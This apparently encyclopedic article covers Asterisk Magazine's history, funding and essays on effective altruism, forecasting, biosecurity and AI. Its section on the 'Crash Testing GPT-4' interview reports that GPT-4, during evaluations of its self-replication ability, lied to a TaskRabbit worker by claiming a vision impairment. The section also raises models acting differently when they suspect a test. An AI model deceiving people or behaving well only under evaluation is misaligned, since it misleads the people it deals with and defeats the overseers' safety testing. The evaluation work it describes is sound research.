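# Asterisk Magazine: its history and its writing on AI, forecasting and existential risk

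## Founding, first issues and funding, 2022 to 2024

Asterisk is an American nonprofit magazine of long essays, interviews and forecasts. It appears four times a year, in print and free online, and Clara Collier has edited it since the first issue in November 2022. The magazine, which now calls itself the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area, grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Critics reply, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, that this is little more than telling people to do good well. The movement gives much of its attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects. EA overlaps with the rationalist community, which centers on the website LessWrong and related blogs, studies how to reason well,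 and worried early about AI.

Collier announced the project in May 2022 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, but she mainly wanted to reach people who care about improving the world and don't routinely read a forum about it. She cared less about topic than about a way of thinking, which she described as taking new ideas seriously, investigating them rigorously and reasoning under uncertainty. In a typical piece, a superforecaster (a person with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts) might explain the reasoning behind a prediction, or a researcher might discuss a problem in their own work. She also asked for historical case studies and for writing on global catastrophes that a general reader could follow. She did not want pure philosophy or promotion of the movement, and she excluded EA's internal affairs because she thought they lacked broad appeal.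 Collier would choose the pieces herself, without peer review, and consult experts where she needed them.

When a reader asked about the name, Collier said it suggested risk, the stars and a certain pedantry, since the magazine would use a lot of footnotes. Another reader pointed out that in sport an asterisk marks a questionable record.

### The first issue

The first issue went online on 21 November 2022, days after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. In *Announcing the first issue of Asterisk*, Collier (2022) asked readers "Sick of FTXcourse?" and offered the issue as a distraction. It covered the replication crisis in science, China's semiconductor industry, American nuclear policy and whether wine is fake. In May, Collier had promised ideas from in and around effective altruism, but on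 the contents page of Asterisk's *Inaugural Issue* the editors declared themselves against "easy answers, lazy metaphors, and the end of life as we know it" without mentioning the movement.

The contents stayed closer to EA. Kelsey Piper's *What We Owe The Future* reviews the bestseller of the same name by William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found EA. The book argues for longtermism, the view that most of humanity's story, perhaps trillions of people, may be still to come, and that people alive today should protect and improve that future if possible. Piper sees the whole problem in "if possible". She writes that people in EA who work on clean water or cash transfers seldom deny that future people matter, but doubt that anyone can predictably make future people's lives better.

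MacAskill answers the doubt with examples: abolitionists changed the following century, and Confucianism beat its rivals and lasted for millennia. Piper accepts the examples but asks how many other people tried to shape the distant future and failed, or founded institutions that later drifted away from their aims. Even the effects of ordinary charity are hard to estimate. The evaluator GiveWell had spent more than a decade studying the value of giving children deworming pills, and had narrowed its error bars only a little. Another problem is that MacAskill's best cases concern effects over a few hundred years, while his arguments depend on effects over thousands. Without the abolitionists, slavery might have lasted decades or centuries longer. Piper calls its end an astonishing triumph, but one justified by what it did for enslaved people and their children and grandchildren.

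Piper sees one way to rescue the case for changing values, known as the "lock-in" argument. If people soon build superintelligent machines that steer civilisation by today's values, those values will matter for a very long time. The argument depends on a particular forecast about AI. In a footnote, MacAskill put the chance of losing control of the future to AI systems this century at around 3%. According to Piper, most longtermists are much more pessimistic and expect people to fail to give AI systems the intended goals, in which case better human values would not help. She would rather work on preventing extinction in the next hundred years, where one can at least name concrete things to build, such as better protective equipment and wastewater surveillance.

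This criticism of the book seems right to methodical readers and sceptics alike, but Piper's demand for odds also applies to her own side. Nobody can count the extinctions that masks and sewage monitors avert, only the equipment itself. Piper claims only that extinction work has "some of the concreteness" that values work lacks, and her preference for it relies on a view of AI that she states but does little to defend. In the EA Forum replies to *What We Owe the Future*, one reader soon cited the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as proof that a movement devoted to managing extreme risks could not manage its own, and thanked Piper for the reminder to pursue more specific aims than changing values.

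In the issue's interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Kevin Esvelt, who runs a biotechnology laboratory at MIT, argues that searching for dangerous viruses is itself dangerous. He counts three or four pandemics a century that kill a million people or more, and guesses that nature holds at least a hundred times as many viruses capable of causing one. Finding one such virus and keeping it away from humans therefore prevents about a hundredth of a pandemic. But at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch. If publication creates a 1% chance each year that someone builds and releases the virus, it causes an expected one pandemic per century, a hundred times the harm prevented.

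Esvelt puts that yearly chance at 0.5% to 3%, and he admits that the estimate rests on one historical example, Seiichi Endo, a virologist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The estimate could be badly wrong without changing his conclusion, because on his other numbers the chance would have to fall to 0.01% a year before the two sides balanced. His premise that the research brings no benefit is more disputable. The US government funded the research believing it would help with vaccines and antivirals. Esvelt replies that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that nobody can run a human trial against a virus that has never infected a human.

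Esvelt groups his proposals under delay, detect and defend. To delay, he would require institutions to insure themselves against causing a catastrophe (he suggests a threshold of around 10 million deaths), use a treaty to ban experiments that establish whether a virus could cause a pandemic, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The leading suppliers say they already screen about 80% of the world's supply. Esvelt's system, Secure DNA, checks orders against short exact sequences hidden among decoys, so that customers cannot extract a list of threats. To detect threats, he would sequence all the genetic material at sites in the air travel network and look for any fragment whose numbers grow exponentially.

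Vaccines cannot be the defence against a deliberate release, because the virus would spread faster than factories could make them. Esvelt wants 30 million protective suits for the people who keep food, water and power going. He also wants indoor lamps emitting light at 200 to 230 nanometres, which he says would clear 99% of airborne pathogens from a room within five minutes. The lamps would not stop transmission between two people in close conversation, and he says the safety studies are unfinished. He expects the lamps to pay for themselves by reducing ordinary illness, which he says costs American employers $300 billion a year.

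Collier's May announcement had already raised the subject with a sample question about plausible pandemic pathogens beyond the usual ones. A commenter objected that most biosecurity researchers in EA would not want the answer published. Collier replied that she had consulted people in the field and thought a magazine could discuss preparation without helping an attacker. Esvelt does this in his interview by naming no candidate virus.

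### Forecasts and prediction markets

Jared Leibowich wrote the piece that Collier had described first in May, in which a superforecaster shows his work. In Asterisk's *Modeling the End of Monkeypox*, he asks how many confirmed US cases there would be by 1 January 2023. The 2022 outbreak was the first to spread widely in Europe or America, so he had no base rate of the usual kind. More than 95% of cases with data were among men who have sex with men, and he set a ceiling by assuming that the virus would keep behaving like a sexually transmitted infection and would not reach the general population. He used only case counts, following the method of Youyang Gu, a data scientist who had beaten more complicated COVID-19 models early in that pandemic using only daily deaths.

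In early August he reasoned as follows:

- The US had 563 confirmed cases on 3 July and 6,599 on 3 August, an increase of 11.7 times in a month.
- Growing awareness would slow this a little, so he rounded down to 10 times, which gave about 66,000 cases by 3 September.
- He guessed that exponential growth would end in late August, and lowered the figure to 50,000.
- He assumed that the outbreak would decline as fast as it had risen, so the peak would mark the halfway point. Doubling 50,000 gave 100,000 cases by the end of the year.

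By September this forecast was clearly far too high. New cases had levelled off at about 2,500 a week in early August. Leibowich blamed his experience of COVID-19, which had led him to expect runaway spread and to underestimate how quickly people would react. Men at risk changed their behaviour, organisers suspended sex parties, and a new way of injecting the vaccine let each vial provide about five times as many doses. He still assumed the curve would be symmetrical but moved its midpoint to 14 August, when the total stood at 13,500 cases. He doubled that to 27,000 and added 3,000 to allow for a slow decline, which made his new forecast 30,000.

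Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, settled its question *What will be the total number of monkeypox cases* at 29,800. His second estimate missed by less than 1%, while his first was more than three times too high. The second was much easier to make, since about 21,500 of the cases had already happened. The first was wrong because he assumed the growth would last longer than it did, not because of bad data. Officials later corrected the July and August counts to 1,219 and 9,933, but running his first step on those figures gives growth of about 8 times and some 81,000 cases by early September, which is worse.

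Leibowich's demonstration gives no probabilities, which is odd for a superforecaster. He says he had low confidence in the symmetry assumption but gives no range for either number, so a reader cannot tell how surprised he should have been in August. The 30 forecasters on Metaculus had a median estimate of 31,200, and the middle half of their estimates fell between 27,400 and 35,300, a range that can be scored against the outcome.

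Asterisk also published criticism of forecasting tools. In February 2024 it ran Jeremiah Johnson's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*, an attack on a favourite tool of the rationalist community. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 90 cents implies a 90% chance. Johnson begins with the aftermath of the American election of November 2020. Well into December, contracts on Joe Biden winning states that had already certified his victory still traded at about 90 cents. Johnson rules out Donald Trump's lawsuits as the explanation, citing another contract on PredictIt, a large market at the time. Most of the money against Biden there was bet on Trump winning by 280 or more electoral votes, which would have required courts to overturn the result in California, yet that contract still cost as much as 9 cents in late November.

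He also cites a bookmaker that made Trump a 53% favourite nationally and Biden the favourite in every swing state. This example is weaker than he allows, because a candidate can be the favourite in each of several states and still have less than a 50% chance of winning enough of them. The comparison from the 2022 midterms is better evidence. FiveThirtyEight, a public statistical model, scored higher than all four market-based sources, even though traders could have copied its published numbers. Only Metaculus, which has no trading, scored higher than FiveThirtyEight. However, the comparison covers a single round of elections, and polling errors tend to go in the same direction across many races on the same night.

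Johnson argues that people bet on politics as fans bet on their team. He cites research in which sports fans predicted their own team's games less accurately the more strongly they identified with it. A market corrects for such bettors only if better-informed ones bet enough money against them, and fees, betting limits and legal doubt kept hedge funds away. Scott Alexander, a leading rationalist blogger who had written the wine essay in the first issue, called this a "pretty reasonable guess" in *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024). The legal obstacle shrank in early October 2024, when a US district court opened the way for regulated betting on elections. An employee of the exchange Kalshi, which had an obvious interest in the ruling, recounted this in Tangle's *Lessons from the election you could bet on*. Johnson had argued for designing prediction markets more carefully, not for giving up on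 them, and under his theory they need larger sums from better-informed traders.

### EA after FTX

After a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, the magazine returned to FTX with *Michael Lewis's Blind Side*, Ricki Heicklen's review of *Going Infinite*, Lewis's book about him. Heicklen says that in January 2022 she decided to leave the trading firm Jane Street for a new crypto company in the Bahamas backed by Bankman-Fried. On a lawyer friend's advice, she sent her new employers a few dozen questions, and a few hours later they told her not to come in the next day. In May she needed work, so she flew to Nassau anyway, and within two weeks she had a job at a nonprofit that depended on grants from the FTX Foundation.

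She examines how intelligent people failed to notice a poorly hidden $8 billion fraud. She argues that vague job titles and untested crypto law made bad conduct hard to identify, and that everyone near the money had reason not to look. The people who did look tended to leave. In April 2018, the whole management team of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, left, along with half the staff. Many of them were effective altruists who thought him dishonest and reckless. Those who stayed or joined later were, on average, more trusting or less scrupulous.

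Heicklen also checks Lewis's arithmetic. In one of Lewis's stories, Bankman-Fried, then an intern at Jane Street, has bet on the largest loss any intern will suffer that day, with losses capped at $100. He pays other interns a dollar each to flip coins with him for nearly $100. The first flip had already produced the maximum loss, so every later one gave away a dollar in expected value, though Lewis presents the scheme as ruthless calculation.

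Her criticism of EA is harsher than anything in Piper's review. The FTX Foundation funded projects to reduce existential risk, where it is very hard to measure whether a grant has done any good, and she thinks this made lavish spending easy to excuse. She has organised her life around the same cause and took FTX money herself. She suspects that her judgement suffered, and wonders whether she would have paid more attention to her doubts if the incentives had been weaker. Most of her remedies are for individuals, such as asking for specifics, getting things in writing and consulting people who have nothing to gain. She also calls for laws and corporate controls, but doesn't examine what happened to the 2018 warnings inside EA or why its leaders kept taking the money. Both questions concern the movement's internal affairs, which Collier had said from the start she did not want to cover.

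### Money and legal structure

Asterisk's own funding came from Open Philanthropy, a different part of EA and the movement's largest funder. In January 2022, four months before Collier announced the magazine, Open Philanthropy recommended $730,000 to "incubate and launch" it. A second grant of $937,231 followed in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy again described a journal on topics related to effective altruism, "among others". Open Philanthropy's *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024) lists a third grant of $1,134,769 in May 2024. The three grants total $2,802,000.

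The first two grants went to Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism in the United States. The Centre was Asterisk's fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money and employs staff for a project that isn't a legal entity. It handled salaries and benefits, but Collier said the magazine was independent and kept full editorial control. The third grant went to Obelus, a nonprofit company that now publishes Asterisk. The copy of Obelus's 2023 tax return on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings, shows zeros throughout, so Asterisk's finances probably moved to Obelus during 2024.

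The 2024 return is the first to show clearly how the magazine is funded. According to Siviq's copy, Obelus took in $1,267,723, of which $1,241,829 was gifts and grants. Sales of physical copies brought in $12,501, about 1% of income and a little over 2% of the $542,823 that Obelus spent. The public version omits donors' names, but if Obelus booked all of Open Philanthropy's May grant that year, the grant made up about 91% of the gifts. Obelus had only just taken over the magazine, so the figures may somewhat overstate or understate its finances, but no plausible correction would show that it could support itself on income from readers. Obelus had two employees, Collier and a managing editor, and paid writers and illustrators about $111,000.

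Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, according to GiveWell. Asterisk still lists a grant from it among its sources of funding, along with other donors and subscriptions, but does not give the amount or date. The May 2024 award is the latest whose amount is known.

Open Philanthropy made all three grants through its work on global catastrophic risks, and said the first two were for "growing and empowering the community of people" who work to reduce them. Asterisk's editors claim full editorial independence and promise to disclose the relationship in any story that mentions a funder. The two statements can both be true, since a funder may hope that good essays will draw readers towards a cause and still leave the editing alone. But that hope is somewhat at odds with Collier's early rule against promoting the movement.

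The magazine's editorial independence has little formal protection. In 2024 Obelus had one voting board member, Collier, and no independent ones, and according to the return on Siviq it made its decisions informally and did not consistently keep minutes. No donor had a board seat, but there was also no outside director to back the editor in a dispute with the organisation that supplied most of the budget. Piper's review in the first issue is weak evidence of independence, even though it criticised the movement's best-known book. She complained that MacAskill had neglected the prevention of extinction, which is the work that Open Philanthropy's programme was paying for.

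## The AI issue of June 2023

Asterisk devoted its third issue to AI. When the editors began commissioning it in January 2023, they thought their main job would be to persuade people outside "a small community of professional worriers" to take the risks seriously. By June the subject was mainstream. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped develop modern neural networks, had publicly said they were worried, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called AI an existential risk. The editors therefore wrote *Why Worry?* for readers who had heard the warnings but suspected hype from people who make their living from AI or from protecting others against it.

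The editors briefly argue that AI systems had become more capable for a decade as developers trained them with more computing power, and that human intelligence is not an obvious ceiling. If the trend continues, they say, machines will be at least as capable as people within our lifetimes. They concede that the trend might break, that such machines might have no goals of their own, and that the language models of 2023 did not live up to their publicity. Their argument is mostly a forecast about capability. It would take a further argument to show that a very capable machine would take control from people, and the editors leave that to other writers. In the masthead of Asterisk's *03*, they claimed every view in the issue as their own, "especially where they contradict each other".

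### Testing for danger

Piper's contribution, *A Field Guide to AI Safety*, covers the camps among researchers who had worked on the problem for over a decade and, according to Asterisk, still disagreed strongly. The disagreements continued into 2024, when *Big Picture AI Safety* reported interviews with 17 experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, but more experts opposed the standard views than the interviewer had expected.

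The issue's most concrete piece on safety is *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. OpenAI had given the centre an early version of GPT-4, then its most capable model, to test before release. Barnes says her team wanted to know whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if nobody tried to stop it. That would require steps such as copying itself to another server and earning the money for hosting.

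The team looked for the easiest route to a takeover, picked out the hardest steps and set them as tasks. They told GPT-4 what tools it had, watched how it failed, and asked whether slightly better tools would have prevented the failure. They had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as its browser and followed its instructions on where to click. Sometimes a person also chose the best of several proposed actions or corrected invented facts. In the episode that made the news, GPT-4 used a worker from TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not admit to being one, and claimed to have a vision impairment.

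Barnes was impressed by how quickly GPT-4 understood its complicated setup, which she had trouble explaining to people. It was much worse at applying knowledge. When asked to run a phishing campaign, it listed the right steps but sent the link before building the website. She thought models at the time could already do many of the basic components of replication.

If the model fails even with a person correcting its mistakes, that is fairly reassuring, but a success with help does not show that it could have managed alone. The help was a substitute for fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task), which the team could not do at the time. The team could also try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that the public would, and could not anticipate tools that other people would build later. They tested mainly what GPT-4 could do, not what it would choose to do. A sufficiently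 capable model might behave well because it suspects a test. To check whether safety training would remove such deception, Barnes suggested training a model to deceive in hidden reasoning, letting a lab see and correct only its visible reasoning, and then checking whether the hidden deception remained.

Barnes's group became METR, where she was head of research when Filan (2024) interviewed her for *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. By late 2026 her worry had become practical, because developers were reporting signs that models could detect when they were being evaluated.

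In *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?*, Robert Long points out that scientists have repeatedly failed to recognise how complex animal cognition is, and asks whether people will make the same mistake with AI. Barnes faced one form of this problem, because a model that fails a task may lack the ability, may have learned to refuse, or may need a better prompt. In 2026 testers still have to guard against both underestimating models and overestimating them. Overestimating is easy because language models learn from human writing and can sound as if they understand things they don't.

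### Forecasts of AI and of jobs

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checks predictions that the researcher Katja Grace collected in 2016 from 352 scientists who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace asked when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Alexander judges the typical answers "just right". By his count, the experts set six dates too early and six too late. (By the dates he prints, eight were too early, counting tasks that AI should already have managed and hadn't, but the errors were mostly small.) Events contradicted only one prediction that the experts had been 90% sure of, that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by the time he wrote.

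Then Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly different people, and the answers were terrible.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting code in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
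| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by June 2023 |

Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 panel expected, and none came later. Some, like the poker result, had already happened when the panel predicted they were years away. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five more, which the panel had expected to take four to ten years.

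Alexander suspects that neither panel was really forecasting. Experts may pick a date that sounds right for a task's difficulty, such as six years away for something hard but feasible, whatever year it is. That habit happened to produce good dates in 2016 and bad ones by 2022. The data partly fit this explanation. Over six years, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if experts had always placed tasks the same distance away, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

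The wording of the question mattered even more. In 2016, Grace asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, which means nearly the same thing, the median answer was 2138, 77 years later.

Other methods did little better. On Metaculus, the predicted date for a modest version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared, rose again, and dropped sharply in April 2022. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy modelled when someone will be willing to pay for enough computing power to train an AI comparable to a human brain. Her model gave 2052 in 2020, and two years later she had moved her own median to 2040. Such models usually assume that computing keeps getting cheaper. Sarah Constantin asks in *The Transistor Cliff* whether physical limits or memory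 bottlenecks will stop the fall in costs, according to Alexander's summary in *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine*.

Alexander still defends forecasting, because people who hear "we don't know" tend to take it as permission to keep believing what they already believed. His best guess was that AI able to do anything humans can do would arrive 10 to 40 years after 2023. AI has since proved theorems that meet the standard in the table's last row, more than a decade before even the 2022 panel expected. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander accepts reports that AI systems have overtaken the best human forecasters.

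Jonathan Mann, a superforecaster, took a narrower question for *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet*: how much would US employment in computer and mathematical occupations change between 2023 and 2025? He predicted growth of 5.5%, from four estimates:

- Without language models, employment would grow by 4%.
- New AI industries would eventually add 10%, and 35% of that would arrive by 2025, which gives 3.5%.
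- Cheaper programming would eventually raise demand for programmers by 5%. Mann scaled this down twice, because he expected 55% of developers to be using the models by 2025 and businesses to have made 35% of the necessary adjustments. That leaves about 1%.
- Automation would eventually remove 15% of jobs, which the same two factors reduce to about 3%.

In the long run, then, his gains and losses from AI cancel out (10 plus 5 minus 15). The forecast shows a net gain from AI by 2025 only because he discounts the new jobs once and the lost jobs twice. He gives no probability for the result. His one explicit range is for adoption, from 35% to 75%, and using either end in his formula changes the answer only to about 6.3% or 4.8%. Most of the 5.5% is ordinary growth unrelated to AI, so even an exactly correct forecast would be little evidence of whether he understood AI's effects.

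He seems to have been right that mass displacement would not come by 2025. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don't Bet on It Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal columnist's finding that software employment was at a record high in February. In May, a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described demand for software engineers as booming, although Meta, Microsoft and others had blamed AI for job cuts. In June, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an essay on his blog which said that more than 160 companies filed mass layoff notices in New York in the first year that the form had a box for AI, and none ticked it. This evidence does not test the 5.5% figure, which refers to a particular official series, and the New York forms are filled in by the employers themselves.

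### The debate on explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection?*, Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and the forecasting group Epoch, debate what happens to the economy if AI can do most or all human tasks. They held the debate in a shared document over a few months. Besiroglu defines explosive growth as at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. He gives it a 65% chance once such AI exists, and Clancy gives it 10% to 20%.

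For income per person, growing at ten times the historical rate means about 20% a year instead of 2%. At 20%, income doubles every 3.8 years rather than every 35. After a decade, people are more than six times as rich, compared with 22% richer at 2%.

Besiroglu's argument starts from the premise that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Output is *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the stock of ideas. Doubling capital and labour doubles *F*, because one can build a second copy of every factory and staff it. But twice as many people also come up with more ideas, so *A* rises too and output more than doubles. For most of history the extra output fed a larger population, which had more ideas, and this loop accelerated growth. It broke because there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce. If AI can replace workers, money can buy more AI workers,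 and the loop starts again. Besiroglu says electricity and computers did not have this effect because neither could fully substitute for a person.

Clancy accepts the logic. He wrote in his newsletter piece *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that fairly mainstream models do imply the claim. But he doubts that the models hold so far outside experience, and answers with a different one, from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing things takes many tasks, all of them necessary. If machines do half of the tasks instantly, progress speeds up only when the displaced workers move to the other half, and then it doubles. If machines instead take over 1% of tasks each year while invention gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%, much as it did through a century of automation.

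On this model, growth explodes only if machines take over all tasks, or take over tasks much faster than before. Besiroglu expects at least the second, and most of his disagreement with Clancy is about that speed. Besiroglu thinks the computing power to automate 90% of tasks will arrive no more than a few decades after the power to automate the first 20%. If machines took over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, as in Clancy's example, getting from 20% to 90% would take about 200 years.

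As evidence that change will be fast, Besiroglu says the computing power used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade, growing about 100-million-fold. Twenty doublings would be only a millionfold, though either increase is enormous. Clancy points out that the economy had not accelerated in the meantime. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as robots that don't yet exist, jobs that nobody has recorded as data, crops that take a season to grow, licences, drug trials, and audiences who want to see a human perform. None would be enough alone, so his argument depends on their combined effect. If some sectors did grow explosively, their output would become cheap and they would shrink as a share of the economy, so the slow sectors would determine overall growth. Besiroglu replies that investors will target whatever is scarce, and that researchers can launch a hundred rocket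 designs at once instead of one a year.

Clancy's list is persuasive that explosive growth would be delayed, but less persuasive that it would be permanently limited, because a much richer society would pay heavily to get round most of the obstacles. As Clancy notes, though, many of Besiroglu's ways round them assume the very powerful AI whose effects are in question. Alexander objected instead that both men treat explosive growth as the strange outcome. In his view, until around 1960 growth had been accelerating on a path towards a singularity in the 2020s, so AI might only return it to that path.

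The bet depends on AI that does nearly everything, which does not yet exist, so neither man has lost. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found "no sign of convergence" among experts. Some expected AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, while others thought world growth could exceed 30% a year. Besiroglu later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, he still expected explosive growth, but not before about 2045.

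### China, chips and the bomb

Asterisk's first issue had carried Karson Elmgren's essay on the Chinese semiconductor industry. For the AI issue, the editors interviewed Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he said that Americans routinely overestimate Chinese AI. They took a 2017 government plan as proof that China was leading in AI, and they hailed the giant model Wu Dao 2.0 as a breakthrough, though it was soon forgotten. Chinese labs had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. Ding thought they were under more pressure to make money than OpenAI was, and so followed approaches that others had already shown to work.

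Ding's larger point is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century the United States invented little but used European chemistry in its factories. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but could not get their advances into industry. Ding found China strong on measures of innovation, such as research spending at its top firms, and mediocre on diffusion. About 100 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 400 American ones. That count seems a rough guide to how many ordinary engineers a country can train, which he wants to measure.

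Ding still called China a fast follower in Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) and put diffusion ahead of breakthroughs in CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025). By late 2026, the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to months. He had also told Asterisk that Chinese companies could not benefit from the faster diffusion that comes with open-source methods, but the best openly released models are now Chinese. His diffusion argument could still hold despite both changes, because it concerns how widely businesses use AI.

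Avital Balwit's *How We Can Regulate AI* proposes regulating AI through the advanced chips used to train it. Balwit, who worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that chips are easier to track than software or ideas. Fewer than two dozen factories can make the advanced ones, and each chip already has an identifying number. She wants a registry of chip owners, and would require anyone with many chips to register large training runs in advance, stating what they will train and how they will test it. Regulators could check these statements by inspecting snapshots of the chips' work, processed to protect trade secrets, though researchers had not yet solved all the technical problems. As a simpler start, data centres could report large runs and verify their customers' identities. Export controls would keep chips out of countries that don't enforce the rules.

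Balwit considers whether developers could escape the rules by linking ordinary computers. She is not very worried, because training GPT-3 would have taken about 10,000 laptops running for a month, and the laptops would have cost $24 million. Falling training costs, discussed elsewhere in the issue, are a more serious problem. Besiroglu estimates that they fall by about 60% a year, which would cut the cost of a $10 million run to about $1,000 in ten years. A registry could therefore cover the newest models while hobbyists became able to train dangerous models from a decade earlier. Balwit says more openly that the rules would be only as good as the safety standards behind them, and that nobody knew how to train a model that reliably refuses to do harm. Lawfare has since described governments as increasingly using computing power to steer AI. Export controls have gone furthest, and Washington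 was still tightening them in late 2026.

In *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, looks for precedents for governing AI in the history of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Sixty years later there were nine. Robichaud thinks most countries that could have built a bomb decided against it because allies offered protection, exporters restricted equipment, cheats risked sanctions or air strikes, and a norm developed against having one. He draws three lessons for AI. The first is that weak rules can grow stronger, as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did over three decades. The second is that regulators need to find an essential input they can control, which for nuclear weapons was enriched uranium and plutonium and for AI is probably computing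 power. The third is that norms can keep countries from doing things they are able to do.

The analogy's main weakness, which Robichaud largely admits, is that inspectors know what a bomb programme looks like, but nobody agrees on which AI work is dangerous. The same chips serve harmless and harmful purposes, and a civilian system could be as dangerous as a military one. The nuclear taboo also came after Hiroshima, and a plan for AI should not depend on a comparable disaster. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials still regularly apply the comparison to superintelligence.

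In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin recounts how Americans in the same period tried to predict when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that it would probably take 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in secret. Physicists with less access to secrets said about five. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. Groves knew that the United States controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He was right that the shortage would slow the Soviets down, but he had not allowed for Stalin's power to force an impoverished country to make any sacrifice.

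Many people settled on "five years", but they meant different things by having a bomb, and they kept saying five years as the years passed. Alexander suspected Grace's experts of the same habit, and AI forecasters in 2026 still disagree about what counts as human-level AI. Gordin's comparison is more convincing than Robichaud's. Most of the Americans got the date wrong even though they were watching one rival build one device that they had already built themselves, and AI forecasters have a harder job. The nuclear precedent for regulating AI is a success, but under easier conditions than AI regulators face.

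## Arguments about the speed and danger of AI, 2025

The central question in three pieces that Asterisk published in 2025 is whether people will have time to learn from weak AI systems before they have to live with strong ones. In a fast takeoff, AI would jump quickly from below human ability to far above it on most intellectual tasks, so people may learn little from today's systems about the stronger ones that follow. Gradualism is the view that AI will improve continuously enough for lessons from weaker systems to help with stronger ones. Continuous progress can still be quick, and some of the confusion in the 2025 debate came from taking "continuous" to mean "slow".

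### A speed limit for AI

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation dated April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan look for observations that would distinguish their views of the future. Cotra was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had just published the Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor. That essay treats AI as a technology like electricity and the internet, and rejects the view that it is a separate, superintelligent species.

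Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An agent that books travel has to fail in real conditions before it can learn to handle unusual cases, and few people want to be its test subjects. He also finds AI research tools more useful than shopping agents, because mistakes have less serious consequences when a tool only produces text than when it takes actions.

Cotra suspects companies can get around this limit. They could train a model on games, code and their own internal work, where data is plentiful, until it needs few examples to learn anything else. In her illustration, 10 million practice runs on video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. She thinks agents are unreliable mainly because they are still worse than people at noticing their own errors and at learning from little data. Once those abilities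 reach human level, much of the unreliability could disappear without years of slow, incremental work. Meanwhile, companies might use AI mostly to speed up AI research, so the public would see only modest products until very late.

Narayanan expects gradual change over decades, whatever happens inside the companies. He also distrusts measures to stop dangerous models from spreading, because when they fail, they fail suddenly, and society faces a strong model without having built defences against weaker ones. Cotra answers that AI-based defences may not hold if the AIs are misaligned and cooperate with one another. She asks what he would do if a trial showed that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather control the materials, for instance by screening, but he accepts that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence were compelling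 and no open model were already as capable.

He is unusually specific about what would change his mind:

- A developer teaches a model a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, wholly or mostly in the lab.
- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- By 2025 or 2026, a general personal assistant can send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it.
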